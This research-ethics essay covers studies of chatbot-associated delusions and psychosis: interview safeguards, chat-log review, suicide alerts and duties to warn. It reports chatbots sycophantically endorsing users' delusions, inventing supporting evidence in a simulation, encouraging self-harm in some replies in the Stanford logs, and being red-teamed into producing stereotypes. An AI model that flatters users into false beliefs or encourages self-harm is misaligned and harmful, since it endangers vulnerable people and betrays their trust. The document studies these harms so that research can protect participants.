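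Several meta-analyses have found no significant harm from asking people about suicide. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* reached this result by combining 13 studies. *What's the harm in asking?* pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked about suicide or self-harm with people who were not, and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-harm or distress. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* covered 18 studies and found small benefits, with slightly fewer suicidal thoughts after exposure to the topic and lower odds of suicidal behaviour (an odds ratio of 0.71). Suicide is too rare for studies of this size to rule out that asking occasionally leads to a death, but they provide no evidence that avoiding the subject is safer.

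A board should therefore not strike questions about suicide from a study of chatbot-associated delusions, but should ask how the team will respond to a worrying answer. The reassuring evidence covers only asking such questions. A chat log may also contain the chatbot's replies to suicidal messages, and in the Stanford logs one in ten of those replies encouraged or assisted self-harm. Nobody has shown that rereading such a reply is as harmless as answering a question about suicidal thoughts.

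### Whether the findings hold for psychosis

Jaffe and colleagues compared participants by trauma history, PTSD symptoms and gender, but none of these comparisons isolates people with psychosis. Paing and colleagues recruited members of an online survey panel in Australia and New Zealand. Some participants in both studies may have had a psychotic episode, but the averages don't separate their reactions from everyone else's.

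The direct evidence is thin and mixed. Of 20 people with bipolar disorder who had taken part in a study that discussed suicide, 17 said that talking about it had not distressed them. In *Participants' perspectives of weekly telephonic mood monitoring in South Africa*, several people who joined a mood-monitoring study after a hospital stay disliked the first assessment, which included two trauma questionnaires. One said that "all blocked memories came back" and called it shocking. Another also had old memories return but thought it had been a good conversation. An interviewer can't know in advance how a participant will react.

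People with psychosis do take part in demanding interviews. *The dynamic interplay between anxiety-related, psychotic, and suicidal experiences* interviewed people with psychosis in Britain about their suicidal thoughts and attempts. Every participant had to be under the care of a National Health Service mental health team and have a named care co-ordinator, so each had a professional who knew them. A chatbot study that recruits through newspaper stories has no such contact unless the team asks each participant to name a professional, or at least a friend.

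Psychosis can itself be traumatic. *Posttraumatic Reactions to Psychosis* asked people whether their symptoms had ever terrified them and whether they had believed that groups of people wanted to hurt them, and asked separately about their treatment. Asking about symptoms matters for screening because the usual definition of PTSD requires actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. A woman who spent a month convinced that her chatbot was being tortured may have nightmares about it without meeting that definition. The interviewers also used participants' own terms, such as "nervous breakdown", and interviewers in chatbot studies could do the same for people who dislike the word "psychosis".

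### Reading the same words again

In *Study* (2015), a University of Nebraska-Lincoln press article, Anna Jaffe and her supervisor David DiLillo explained why participants can usually tolerate trauma research. Speaking about a trauma is different from living through it, the participant can stop at any time, and the original threat is gone. A questionnaire doesn't expose an assault survivor to the assault again, but a chat log preserves the chatbot's replies word for word. If flattering replies helped to build a delusion, a participant who rereads them is exposed again to one of its causes.

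*First- and Third-Person Perspectives in Psychotic Disorders and Mood Disorders* (Islam, Scarone and Gambini, 2010) reports the nearest experiment on this, done in Milan. The researchers recorded 92 hospital patients describing their delusions. Two to three weeks later, 79 of the patients listened to actors perform their own interviews word for word, then said whether they found the story believable and whether they thought an interviewer would. Fifty-three still found it believable and still thought an interviewer would. Thirteen gained at least some insight, including three who gained full insight. Five lost insight. Before listening, they had realised that an interviewer would doubt them, but afterwards they no longer did.

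The patients who gained insight were also those whose delusions had eased most between the two sessions, and all 79 were taking medication. The study had no comparison group, so the tape may have neither helped nor harmed them. *Video Recording Patients for Direct Care Purposes* describes a controlled trial from 2012 that showed some patients film of their own psychotic behaviour and others a film of an actor. Insight rose in both groups, with no significant difference between them. These results weaken both the fear that revisiting old beliefs causes relapse and the hope that it cures people. Neither recording contained a second voice that agreed with the patient, as a chatbot conversation can.

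*The LifeStories project* gives some idea of how seeing old records can affect people without psychosis. Its researchers followed up adults who had been placed in Swiss infant care institutions and showed them archived information about themselves. They referred six people (5%) to the project's psychologists, five of them after they had seen this information. On a questionnaire, only three participants reported negative consequences, and none of them expected these to last.

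Rereading a conversation in the chatbot's own app also creates a risk that the participant will restart it, because the reply box is just below the last message. Researchers who need a participant to look at a passage should print it or put it in a plain document.

### The interviews with nine people

*Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, a conference poster by Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), describes an interview study of people who had been through these episodes. The researchers wanted to know what the experience had been like and how people made sense of it afterwards. They recruited nine participants from an online community for people with these experiences and began interviewing in November 2025. By April 2026 they had 15 participants. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes and were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer followed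 a list of topics but could pursue what came up.

Over half of the nine participants first used a chatbot for practical work, according to Mills Rodrigo. Their use then widened into emotional support, role-play or long collaborations on subjects such as quantum physics and cryptography. Some participants had publicised their ideas or pursued patents, and some had lost money or strained relationships. Looking back, they used words such as "Stupid" and "I was just wrong".

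The poster does not describe how the team screened or supported participants, and it gives no measure of how they felt afterwards. The study shows that people will sit through a long interview on the subject, but an ethics board can't judge from it how safe the interview was. The participants were also at lower risk than someone who still half believes the delusion, because all nine identified themselves as having been in a delusional spiral, which implies at least some insight, and they belonged to a community of people who understood.

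One participant quoted on the poster said, "I won't stop using chatbots, because I'm too productive with them." Another had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral. So some interviewees will probably go home and discuss the interview with the same chatbot. An interviewer can ask about this before the session ends and suggest that the participant talk to a person that evening instead.

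### Safeguards in the KAIST study

A study at KAIST, a South Korean university, is an example of how to protect participants carefully when researchers know that the material will hurt them. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, a group many Koreans look down on. Participants spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot produce insulting stereotypes about people like themselves.

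The recruitment notice warned of offensive content. All applicants filled in the Korean version of the Impact of Event Scale, a questionnaire on trauma symptoms. The team excluded the seven who reported any hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness, and gave them information about counselling. Participants had to confirm their consent aloud after hearing it explained. Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched each video session for signs of distress and could end it. Participants could stop whenever they liked and still receive full payment. Afterwards, they did a breathing exercise, an interview and a debriefing, and had access to free counselling for a week.

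Distress still rose sharply, by about one standard deviation (a Cohen's d of 1.08). People also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their own group, though their individual self-esteem held steady. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that the future might not turn out well. One person asked to stop ten minutes early. Nobody reported lasting distress during the week when counselling was on offer, but the researchers took no formal measurements after the day of the task. Safeguards of this kind can identify people who are struggling and get them help, but they did not prevent distress here.

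Full payment for participants who leave early is an easy protection to adopt, but research teams still miss it. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), an interview study of people with mental disorders who use chatbots, participants who stopped early received only part of the money. Someone who needs the full fee may then stay in an interview they ought to leave.

Screening that excludes everyone with a sleep problem or any watchfulness might rule out many of the people researchers want to study, so postponing the interview is often better than refusing it. A trauma questionnaire also gives little information about delusions. The team should ask how many hours the person has slept over the past few nights, whether they have talked to the chatbot about the old belief this week, and how sure they are now, from 0 to 100, that it was true.

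Asking participants to rate their conviction again at the end would catch a rise that monitors could miss. The KAIST researchers were looking for distress, which a trained observer can often see, but a participant whose conviction climbs from 10 to 60 while reading may look interested, talkative and cheerful. In the KAIST study, 14 of the 20 participants thought 45 minutes was too short. In a study of people prone to mania, eagerness to continue would be a reason to take a break.

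Monitors also need to know how to stop a session. If an interviewer ends it abruptly because a participant has started to cry, the participant may conclude that her reaction was abnormal. It is usually better to pause, ask what she wants to do and move to an easier subject. But if a delusion is returning, the interviewer should put the chat log away even if the participant wants to continue.

### Who should read the log

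Researchers can read the chat log without the participant, ask the participant to choose excerpts, or go through passages with them. The burden on the participant differs greatly between these methods.

If researchers read the chat logs without the participant, the participant doesn't have to see the old messages again. Researchers can answer many questions from the logs alone, such as how often the chatbot claimed to be conscious or whether the person began sending messages later at night. But the logs can't show what the person thought and didn't type. Someone may have written "that's amazing" while doubting everything the chatbot said.

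Asking participants to pick excerpts leaves them in control, but it may be the hardest option for them because they may have to search through months of conversation, probably at home, alone and in the evening. To avoid this, researchers can ask which moments the person remembers and find the passages for them. A donor who wants to check the file for private details before handing it over has to do the same search, and the team could offer to do it with them over several short sessions.

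A researcher who reads the conversations with the participant can notice a change in the participant's state, and reading together is the best way to learn why a particular reply was convincing. But it also exposes the participant to that reply again. At 20 seconds a message, reading 4,000 messages would take about 22 hours. A joint session can cover perhaps 20 messages, so somebody has to choose them, and a researcher who picks the most bizarre ones will shame the participant and get a distorted account.

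By default, researchers should read the conversations first and then interview the participant from a plain timeline ("in the second week you began to talk about encryption") without showing any text. They should show the chatbot's actual words only when the research question depends on the wording, the participant has been well for some months, and a clinician is present or nearby. Until someone has measured how reading the conversations with participants affects their conviction in their beliefs as well as their mood, ethics boards should treat it as more than minimal risk. The first teams to try it should measure both effects and publish the results.

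Rereading isn't always bad for people, and many do it without any researcher asking. LAist's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* describes Micky Small, a screenwriter whose chatbot twice sent her to meet a soulmate who didn't exist. Afterwards she pored over the conversations to understand what had happened, and she is still discussing them with her therapist. But she chose when to reread them, and her therapist can keep supporting her, which a research interviewer usually won't be around to do.

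### Shame and grief

Recovering from a delusion can be the most distressing part of the experience. Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter, believed that he and ChatGPT had discovered mathematics that could break encryption. In NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he says that the most traumatic moment of his life was when the chatbot told him none of it was real, and that he began to have suicidal thoughts. An interviewer's sceptical question could cause the same distress in someone who is still partly convinced. Interviewers therefore shouldn't argue with the belief or endorse it to keep the conversation going.

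Some people also miss the chatbot. Companionship was the most common reason for use in the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, at 20%. Small told LAist that she had felt a sense of purpose and companionship. Moore and colleagues end their paper with a message in which a participant suggests that the chatbot may not have known it was lying, and stays loyal to it because "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, the model that Small was using, so some donors have only the log left from the relationship. Trauma questionnaires don't cover missing the source of the harm. An interviewer should ask about it, because a participant who is grieving may want to go back to the chatbot.

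Shame and grief make group interviews awkward. A founder of the Human Line Project's support group told NPR that the group's hardest moments come when someone recently out of a spiral still speaks reverently of their chatbot in front of people who feel they have lost a relative to one. Moderators who know the members can handle this, and James, who went through a spiral himself, finds the tension useful. A research team meeting everyone for the first time should interview the users and the relatives separately.

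### Bereaved relatives

Relatives of people who died can also take part, and the evidence on interviewing them is fairly reassuring. In *The Reactions of Adolescents, Parents and Clinicians to Participating in Qualitative Research*, a study of young people bereaved by suicide or another traumatic death, most participants reported no distress and found the interviews helpful. Adolescents had the highest distress scores, but these were still low. For *Carers' Motivations for, and Experiences of, Participating in Suicide Research*, the researchers responded to reviewers' worries about safety by adding two questions to the end of a survey, on why carers had taken part and how it had felt, which any team could do.

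These relatives talked about a death they already knew about, but a mother who opens her son's chat log may learn what he thought of her, or read the chatbot's last reply to him. Comparing themselves with the chatbot can also hurt relatives, even when no one has died. The same Human Line founder, whose marriage ended after his wife began to communicate with spirits through ChatGPT, told NPR that hearing how intimately people had felt heard made him wonder whether he had failed to provide that.

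Families can donate a log without reading it, and researchers should tell them this. The team should ask beforehand whether the family wants to know what it finds. If they do, the team should show them any passage about their relative before publication. Some families will want to read the whole log, and it would be wrong to hide it from parents who already own the laptop, but the researchers can offer to have somebody with the family when they read it.

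### Strain on the researchers

If researchers read the conversations without the participant, they spare the participant distress but take it on themselves. At ten seconds a message, the longest of the Stanford logs would take about 337 hours to read, or more than eight working weeks of reading about one person's delusions. An AI model can do most of the sorting, but the messages it flags for a human to check are the ones about suicide and violence, so the remaining work is shorter but more upsetting.

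The Common Rule protects research participants, and ethics reviews rarely consider how a study will affect the people running it. *A scoping review of recommendations in the English language on conducting research*, which covers studies of people exposed to trauma, collects advice that teams could still follow. Supervisors should understand trauma, and training should cover how the material may affect researchers, including those with a trauma history. Teams should also pace the work and leave time for recovery.

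A project that studies chat logs could limit how much researchers read each day, assign two people to every log that ends in a death, and let researchers hand a log to a colleague without giving a reason. Some of the best readers will be researchers who have had psychosis or mania, because they may recognise what an outsider would miss. They may also be more affected by reading hours of a chatbot telling someone that they are chosen. The project should let them decide which logs to take and budget for their supervision from the start, since funding will be hard to find once somebody is unwell.

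## Signs of danger in a log or a session

The person who checks the flagged messages may be the first person to learn that someone has chosen a date to die. Researchers who know about a serious danger and can reduce it without much burden have a duty to act, even though reading the log didn't cause the danger. This duty doesn't come from research rules, which mostly guard against harm that a study causes. Researchers who recruited someone because of his psychosis also have more reason to act than a stranger who read the same words online.

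A suicide plan or a threat against someone else can justify breaking a promise of confidentiality, but a relapse usually can't. Suppose a woman's latest messages show that she again believes her chatbot is a trapped spirit. A researcher should ring her, ask how she is sleeping and offer to help her contact her clinic. If she declines and nobody is in danger, the researcher has to accept her decision. Threats against others are harder to handle because the target never signed a consent form and may have no other way of learning about the danger.

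### How recent the message is

In a live session, the researcher can ask the participant directly about suicide risk. Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, surveyed a panel of scientists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people with lived experience of suicidal thoughts. The panel strongly agreed that researchers should find out how much the person wants to die, whether they intend to act, and whether they have a plan and the means. In a remote session, the researcher also needs to know the participant's location. Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, asked for people's location during each risk call and deleted it afterwards. An interviewer should ask for it at the start of the session, because a participant who becomes frightened may refuse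 to give it.

The danger in a log uploaded last week may be as current as in a live session, but nobody is talking to the writer. Research teams tend to remove names before they read the logs. For safety, someone should first check the newest messages, within a working day of the upload, while the name is still attached. Nock and colleagues' panel wanted teams to respond within 12 hours of learning that a participant is at imminent risk. By that standard, a team that leaves a log unopened for three months isn't late, so boards should count from the upload.

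If a two-year-old log contains a suicide plan with a date, that date has passed, and a donor who sent the log himself has survived. A sudden call about one sentence he wrote at his worst could shame or frighten him. It is better to ask all donors how they are when they donate, and to give all of them crisis numbers. A clinician on the team should still review old threats against people the donor may live with, particularly children.

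Researchers can't do any of this if the log has no name attached. In the Stanford study, names were removed from the logs before the analysis. In their ethics statement, Moore and colleagues mention board approval, de-identification and staff training, but give no procedure for responding to a current danger. One user had written about killing staff at an AI company. If that message had been only a week old when the researchers confirmed it, they might have had no one to contact.

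### Keeping a way back to the donor

One remedy is for a go-between to hold the key, the list of names and file numbers that also lets donors withdraw their logs. A researcher who finds a recent plan gives the go-between the file number, and the go-between calls the donor. This works only if the go-between has trained staff on duty, so a hospital's on-call team would be a better choice than a volunteer support group, which is not a crisis service.

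Researchers can also ask participants to name a contact person in advance. Momentum, an Australian trial of online therapy for people aged 14 to 27 at ultra-high risk of psychosis, requires this for entry, according to Mangelsdorf, Cagliarini and colleagues (2025) in *Can a digital intervention 'Momentum' improve social functioning and transdiagnostic symptoms*. *A methodological proof-of-concept of a data-driven, personalized, blended digital health intervention* has the same requirement, and staff turned to the contact person if they couldn't reach a participant within 24 hours. In *Adaptation and evaluation of a digital dialectical behaviour therapy for youth*, Hedemann, Lu and colleagues (2025) plan a similar trial in Canada with a protocol for acute suicidality or psychosis, but their published entry criteria don't mention a contact person.

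Requiring participants to name a contact excludes those who have nobody to name, who may be the most isolated chatbot users. Nock and colleagues' panel wanted researchers to collect at least one contact, but 86% of its members opposed making people agree to conditions such as staying in treatment. A sensible compromise is to ask everyone for a contact and to accept a clinic or a support worker in place of a relative. Participants should also be able to name people whom the team must not call, such as a husband whose wife has a delusion that he is persecuting her.

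The consent form has to state the limit on confidentiality whichever route the team chooses. The panel agreed unanimously that participants should know that their answers can lead researchers to intervene and break confidentiality, and that they shouldn't rely on the study to keep them alive.

Telling participants about the limit can lead them to hide suicidal thoughts, as Knorr and Ammerman found. They sent surveys to people with recent suicidal thoughts three times a day for a month, and phoned anyone who reported moderate or strong thoughts of killing themselves. Of the 81 people who recalled having suicidal thoughts during a survey, 59% admitted afterwards that they had hidden or understated them. Among those who considered doing so, most didn't want the phone call, about half feared that emergency services would come to check on them, and a third feared being forced into hospital. They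 had these fears even though the researchers had explained that survey answers alone would not lead to a home visit. The team completed 78 risk calls with 33 people and never needed the police or a hospital.

Donors of chat logs can do the same by deleting the worst messages before they upload. Some teams avoid this problem by keeping participants anonymous. *Study Protocol for an Ecological Momentary Assessment Study* describes a German project on suicidal thoughts that doesn't ask for names. For anonymous studies, Nock and colleagues' panel accepted automated referrals to help, which is reasonable for a questionnaire. A team that collects logs without names should at least refuse conversations that ended in the past few months, so that it is unlikely to read about a danger it could have prevented.

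### How existing studies watch for danger

Studies that monitor suicidal thoughts by phone have the most experience with alerts, but they share no common standard. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, a Chinese study, researchers contacted participants within 15 minutes of an alert and called their parents if they didn't reply within another 15. *SIMON*, another monitoring study, did not respond to alerts in real time, partly because experts disagree on how to judge someone's current risk and partly because the data upload only over Wi-Fi. *A Systematic Review of Ecological Momentary Assessment Procedures of Self-Harm* found that over half of such studies in young people didn't report their safety procedures in any detail.

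Momentum is closer to chatbot research, because its clinicians monitor what people at risk of psychosis write. They check all text on the platform twice a day on weekdays and once a day at weekends. Software blocks posts containing worrying keywords until a moderator has looked at them. When clinicians see signs of danger, they can assess the young person, alert the named contact or call emergency services. They also look for worsening symptoms and can temporarily suspend someone's account after discussing it with them.

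Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, tested their company's chatbot on 125 adults for two weeks. A classifier tuned to miss as little as possible screened every conversation. It flagged 10 people (8%): five for possible harm to themselves, two for harm to others and three for harm from others. Clinicians read each flagged transcript within two hours and found that none met the threshold for a phone call. The "harm to self" alerts came from remarks about such things as feeling like a burden or fearing a relative's death. The company had excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts or serious mental illness, so there may have been no emergencies to catch. The study shows that clinicians can keep up with the alerts in a small, low-risk group, but not that the system catches emergencies.

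Alerts are much more frequent in groups at higher risk. Brenner, Sullan and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide risk and REDCap*, report 200 alerts in a trial with 69 American veterans who had depression or suicidal thoughts. Clinicians judged that 125 of the alerts needed a call, and reached the participant in 89 cases. They rated the immediate risk as high in one case, intermediate in five and low in 83. In a second trial, with 279 sailors, the team reached the participant after 38 of 55 alerts. Nobody was in imminent danger, but the clinician found an increased risk in 18 of the 38 cases. Whether an alert counts as false therefore depends on whether it is meant to detect imminent danger or any increased risk.

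### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a study includes 1,000 chatbot sessions, and the participant is in an emergency in five of them. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% catches four of the five emergencies and misses one. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also wrongly flags about 50 of the other 995 sessions. Only 4 of its roughly 54 alerts, or 7%, are for real emergencies.

The table shows the effects of making the detector more sensitive. All the rates are assumptions for illustration, and reading time is based on 20 minutes per alert.

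| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alerts | Real share of alerts | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 3 | 2 | 10 | 23% | 4 hours |
| 80% | 5% | 4 | 1 | 50 | 7% | 18 hours |
| 100% | 15% | 5 | 0 | 149 | 3% | 51 hours |

False alerts outnumber real ones because emergencies are rare, and a better detector only partly changes that. The false-alert rate will probably be higher among people at risk than among healthy people, since people at risk may want to talk about voices, death and persecution. The detector may also miss a larger share of emergencies than the developer measured, because it cannot flag what people decide not to type.

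In the middle row, reading takes 18 hours. If the clinician then phones one person in three and spends 40 minutes on each, including failed attempts, the calls add 12 hours. The total is 30 hours over four weeks, less than a fifth of a full-time job. Promising to review every alert within two hours, day and night, takes far more staff time, because someone must be on call for all 168 hours of the week, and at least four people are needed to share them. A small team can avoid this by opening the chatbot to participants only when a clinician is on duty.

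An unnecessary phone call may teach a participant to hide things next time, while a false alert that a clinician reads and dismisses does them little harm. Researchers should therefore set the detector to flag even doubtful cases and be much more selective about whom they ring. They also need to fit the response to the study, as *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* argues, because calling people every time they report self-injury would defeat a study of self-injury. Similarly, a team that studies delusions can't ring participants each time they express one, but it could ring when a delusion comes with lost sleep, a plan to act or a named enemy.

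### Duties to warn

In *Tarasoff*, the best-known American ruling on threats, California's supreme court held in 1976 that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person whom a patient threatens. Some other states now require therapists to warn, while others only permit it. These laws mainly cover clinicians and their patients, so it is often unclear whether they apply to a computer scientist who reads donated logs. A psychiatrist on the same team may have a duty that her colleagues don't. England has no general duty to warn, but professional guidance lets doctors disclose information to prevent serious harm.

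A Certificate of Confidentiality generally stops researchers from volunteering identifiable information to outsiders, so a team that wants to be free to warn a threatened neighbour should get the donor's permission in the consent form. The board should ask a lawyer who knows the local rules to read the wording, and should decide in advance whether the team will warn when the law allows it but doesn't require it. If a recent threat names a person and describes a plan, the team should warn that person, because their life matters more than the donor's privacy.

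### When emergency help does harm

Suppose a man tells only his chatbot that he believes an AI company is watching him through it. If police arrive because somebody read the conversation, his belief has become partly true. In a similar case, a patient quoted in *From Disciplinary Societies to Societies of Control* wrote something on Twitter and the police came to his house. *Racialised experience of detention under the Mental Health Act* describes a young man who called the police because he feared a break-in. He refused to get into an ambulance because he thought he was being kidnapped, so he was arrested and ended up in isolation on a ward without any explanation.

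*Who you gonna call?* (Karystianis, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how such calls usually end. It examines 100 police reports from New South Wales about people with a reported psychotic disorder. Seventy-one of the events ended with a trip to hospital and 55 with detention under the Mental Health Act. Police recorded using force in five, but the officers wrote these accounts themselves, and the reports also mention nine people restrained and seven handcuffed. The paper cites an estimate that people with serious mental illness are about 11 times as likely as others to experience police force.

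Some encounters with police go well. One person, called Phoenix in *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care*, had been beaten and handcuffed by police in earlier crises but remembered two officers who "just spoke to me and treated me like a person". A research team that never calls for help may leave someone to die. Nock and colleagues' panel split evenly on whether researchers should ask police to check on a participant at high risk, and some members called it the last option.

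When a log or session shows signs of danger, researchers should try the participant first, then the named contact or the treating clinician, then a mobile crisis team or an ambulance, and the police last. Calling the police makes sense when a life is in immediate danger and nobody else can get there in time. While participants are well, researchers can also ask what would frighten them in a crisis and tell whoever responds.

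### What to settle before opening the first log

A protocol written after the first alarming message is too late, because by then the names may be gone and the consent form signed. Before any log arrives, the team and the board should agree on:

- who checks new files, on which days, and how many hours after the upload;
- how recent a message must be to count as a current danger, and who judges the doubtful cases;
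- when the team removes names, who keeps the key, and how to reach that person on a Sunday;
- which signs lead to a closer reading, a phone call, a call to the named contact or an emergency call, with relapse listed separately from suicide and violence;
- what the team does when nobody answers, and after how many attempts;
- who decides whether to warn the target of a threat, and which lawyer they consult;
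- what the team records about each alert, so that it can publish how many were real.

The team should then rehearse its response. On a Friday evening, a colleague can upload an invented log whose last message describes a suicide plan for Sunday, and time how long it takes for the phone to ring.

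## Experiments that expose people at risk to a chatbot

Researchers who run an experiment choose the chatbot and ask people to talk to it, so they are responsible for the conversation's effects on those people. Under the Belmont Report, researchers should consider whether a study needs human subjects at all. That is a realistic question here because, since 2025, several teams have tested chatbots on simulated users instead of real ones.

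### What simulated users can answer

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called psychosis-bench. A clinician wrote 16 conversations with 12 user messages each. The imaginary user starts out lonely or curious, begins to see hidden patterns, becomes convinced, and finally wants help acting on the delusion. In half of the conversations the user states the delusion openly, and in the other half the user hides it behind requests that sound harmless. The researchers ran the conversations with eight chatbots and had another AI model score the replies from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (agrees with it or adds to it). The average score was 0.91, and the chatbots ranged from 0.26 (Claude Sonnet 4) to 1.34 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). The chatbots advised the user to seek help in only 37% of the turns where the researchers looked for such advice, and they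 did worse when the delusion was hidden.

Twelve messages is short compared with the months that some people spend talking to a chatbot. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, used a conversation of 116 turns. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. The team then sent 16 test messages to five models, preceded by none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, with the chatbot's replies presented as the model's own. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to respond worse as the history grew longer, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more firmly. A short test can therefore make a chatbot look safer or more dangerous than it is.

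*DelusionEval*, which replays real users' conversations, shows that newer models are not always safer. GPT-4o gave delusional replies to 50% of the messages, compared with 32% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 16% for the newer GPT-5.4. The University of Oxford describes a larger audit, SIM-VAIL, led by Veith Weilnhammer. It ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with conditions such as mania, psychosis or depression, some of whom tried to get the chatbot to endorse a risky plan. Worrying replies were widespread, though less so in newer models. Replacing a single bad reply early in a conversation made the rest of it safer. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, the conversations had at most ten turns, and simulated psychosis and mania caused the most concern. The simulated users deliberately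 pushed the chatbots, so the results don't show how often such replies occur in ordinary use.

Tests like these can show which chatbot is more likely to go along with a delusion, whether a long conversation makes it worse, and whether a proposed fix works. They put no participants at risk, and a team should run them before experimenting on people. But they can't show a real person's beliefs changing. In psychosis-bench, the clinician scripted the user to become more deluded whatever the chatbot replies. In *DelusionEval*, a program scores the new chatbot's reply, and the next message is the one the original user sent to the original chatbot.

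An AI model that plays the user can at least react to what the chatbot writes, but it is hard to check whether it reacts as a person would. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two co-authors with doctoral training in clinical psychology rated simulated messages for distress and delusional content. They saw each message on its own, so their ratings can show that single messages sound right, but not that the changes between them are realistic. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), nine evaluators read conversations with simulated patients. Their average ratings were 3.57 for the patients' clinical realism and 4.27 for whether the harms that followed made clinical sense.

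In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modeled a chatbot user mathematically. The user starts undecided on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, the chatbot replies with one piece of evidence, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a probability. Each piece of evidence shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 toward one answer, so 12 more pieces for one answer than for the other take her from 50% to 99% certainty. An impartial chatbot picks the evidence at random, while a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing it if necessary.

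The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never became certain of the wrong answer. With a fully sycophantic one, this happened half the time. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence, or warning the user about sycophancy, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. So a person doesn't have to be ill or irrational to become certain of something false. But the result depends on assumptions about how much weight people give to a chatbot's replies, and researchers need to study real people to test them.

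Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in laboratory tests, but with less than 35% when people described the same kind of problem in conversation. For delusions, tests with simulated users could overstate the risk, because real users might be more sceptical than a persona that plays along. Such tests could also understate it, because real users might be easier to convince when the conversation is about their own lives. *DelusionEval* did not include conversations with real or simulated people because its team found such an experiment too difficult to design.

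### Sycophancy experiments on the general public

Several teams have tested sycophantic chatbots on ordinary volunteers. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 online participants tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A popular chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident but no closer to finding the rule. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners worked on problems with a more or less sycophantic chatbot, and the less sycophantic one corrected more of their wrong beliefs. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a past conflict with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version were afterwards more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship and more inclined to use the chatbot again.

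The largest of these experiments suggests the opposite. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gave 1,500 people some of 30 decisions to make, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic and offered 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. A version made more sycophantic weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% expected the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann think people picked up useful information from the chatbot and allowed for its flattery.

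These findings conflict less than they seem to. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the experiment on conflicts compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that pushed back, so it can't show whether the sycophantic one was worse than no chatbot. The topic probably matters too. A chatbot has information about investing that a participant lacks, so even a flattering answer contains something new. Its only information about a quarrel with a sister is what the user has typed, and a growing suspicion about the neighbours is more like the quarrel.

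A board can learn little from this about people at risk. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* checked whether attitudes to AI, demographics, personality and experience with AI affected the result of its live experiment, but did not check psychiatric history. If an online panel screens out people who have been psychotic or manic, the experiment has no data on them, and if it doesn't, their results are averaged with everyone else's. If, say, one adult in 50 has had an episode, an experiment with 1,500 people would include about 30 of them, and all 30 could get much worse without visibly changing the overall result.

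### Provoking symptoms with drugs

Psychiatrists have run symptom-provocation studies, which deliberately bring on or worsen patients' symptoms for a short time to study them. Donald Rosenstein, then a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health, defended the method in *Psychiatric Symptom Provoking Studies*, his 1998 testimony to the National Bioethics Advisory Commission. He described a study of people who had recovered from depression on drugs that act on serotonin. They drank a mixture that lowers tryptophan, which the body needs to make serotonin, and some of their symptoms briefly returned. People who had recovered on a drug that works differently were much less likely to react, which is evidence about how the serotonin drugs work.

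Rosenstein recalled that the bioethicist Frank Miller had been bothered by the idea of a doctor "taking someone who was sick and making them feel worse". The two later wrote a paper about when such studies are acceptable. Rosenstein told the commission that he was comfortable with enrolling a participant who has capacity, knows that the study is not treatment, expects brief distress and gets careful follow-up. He was much less comfortable with recruiting someone who was acutely ill, and he thought it wrong to take a stable patient off medication only to provoke symptoms.

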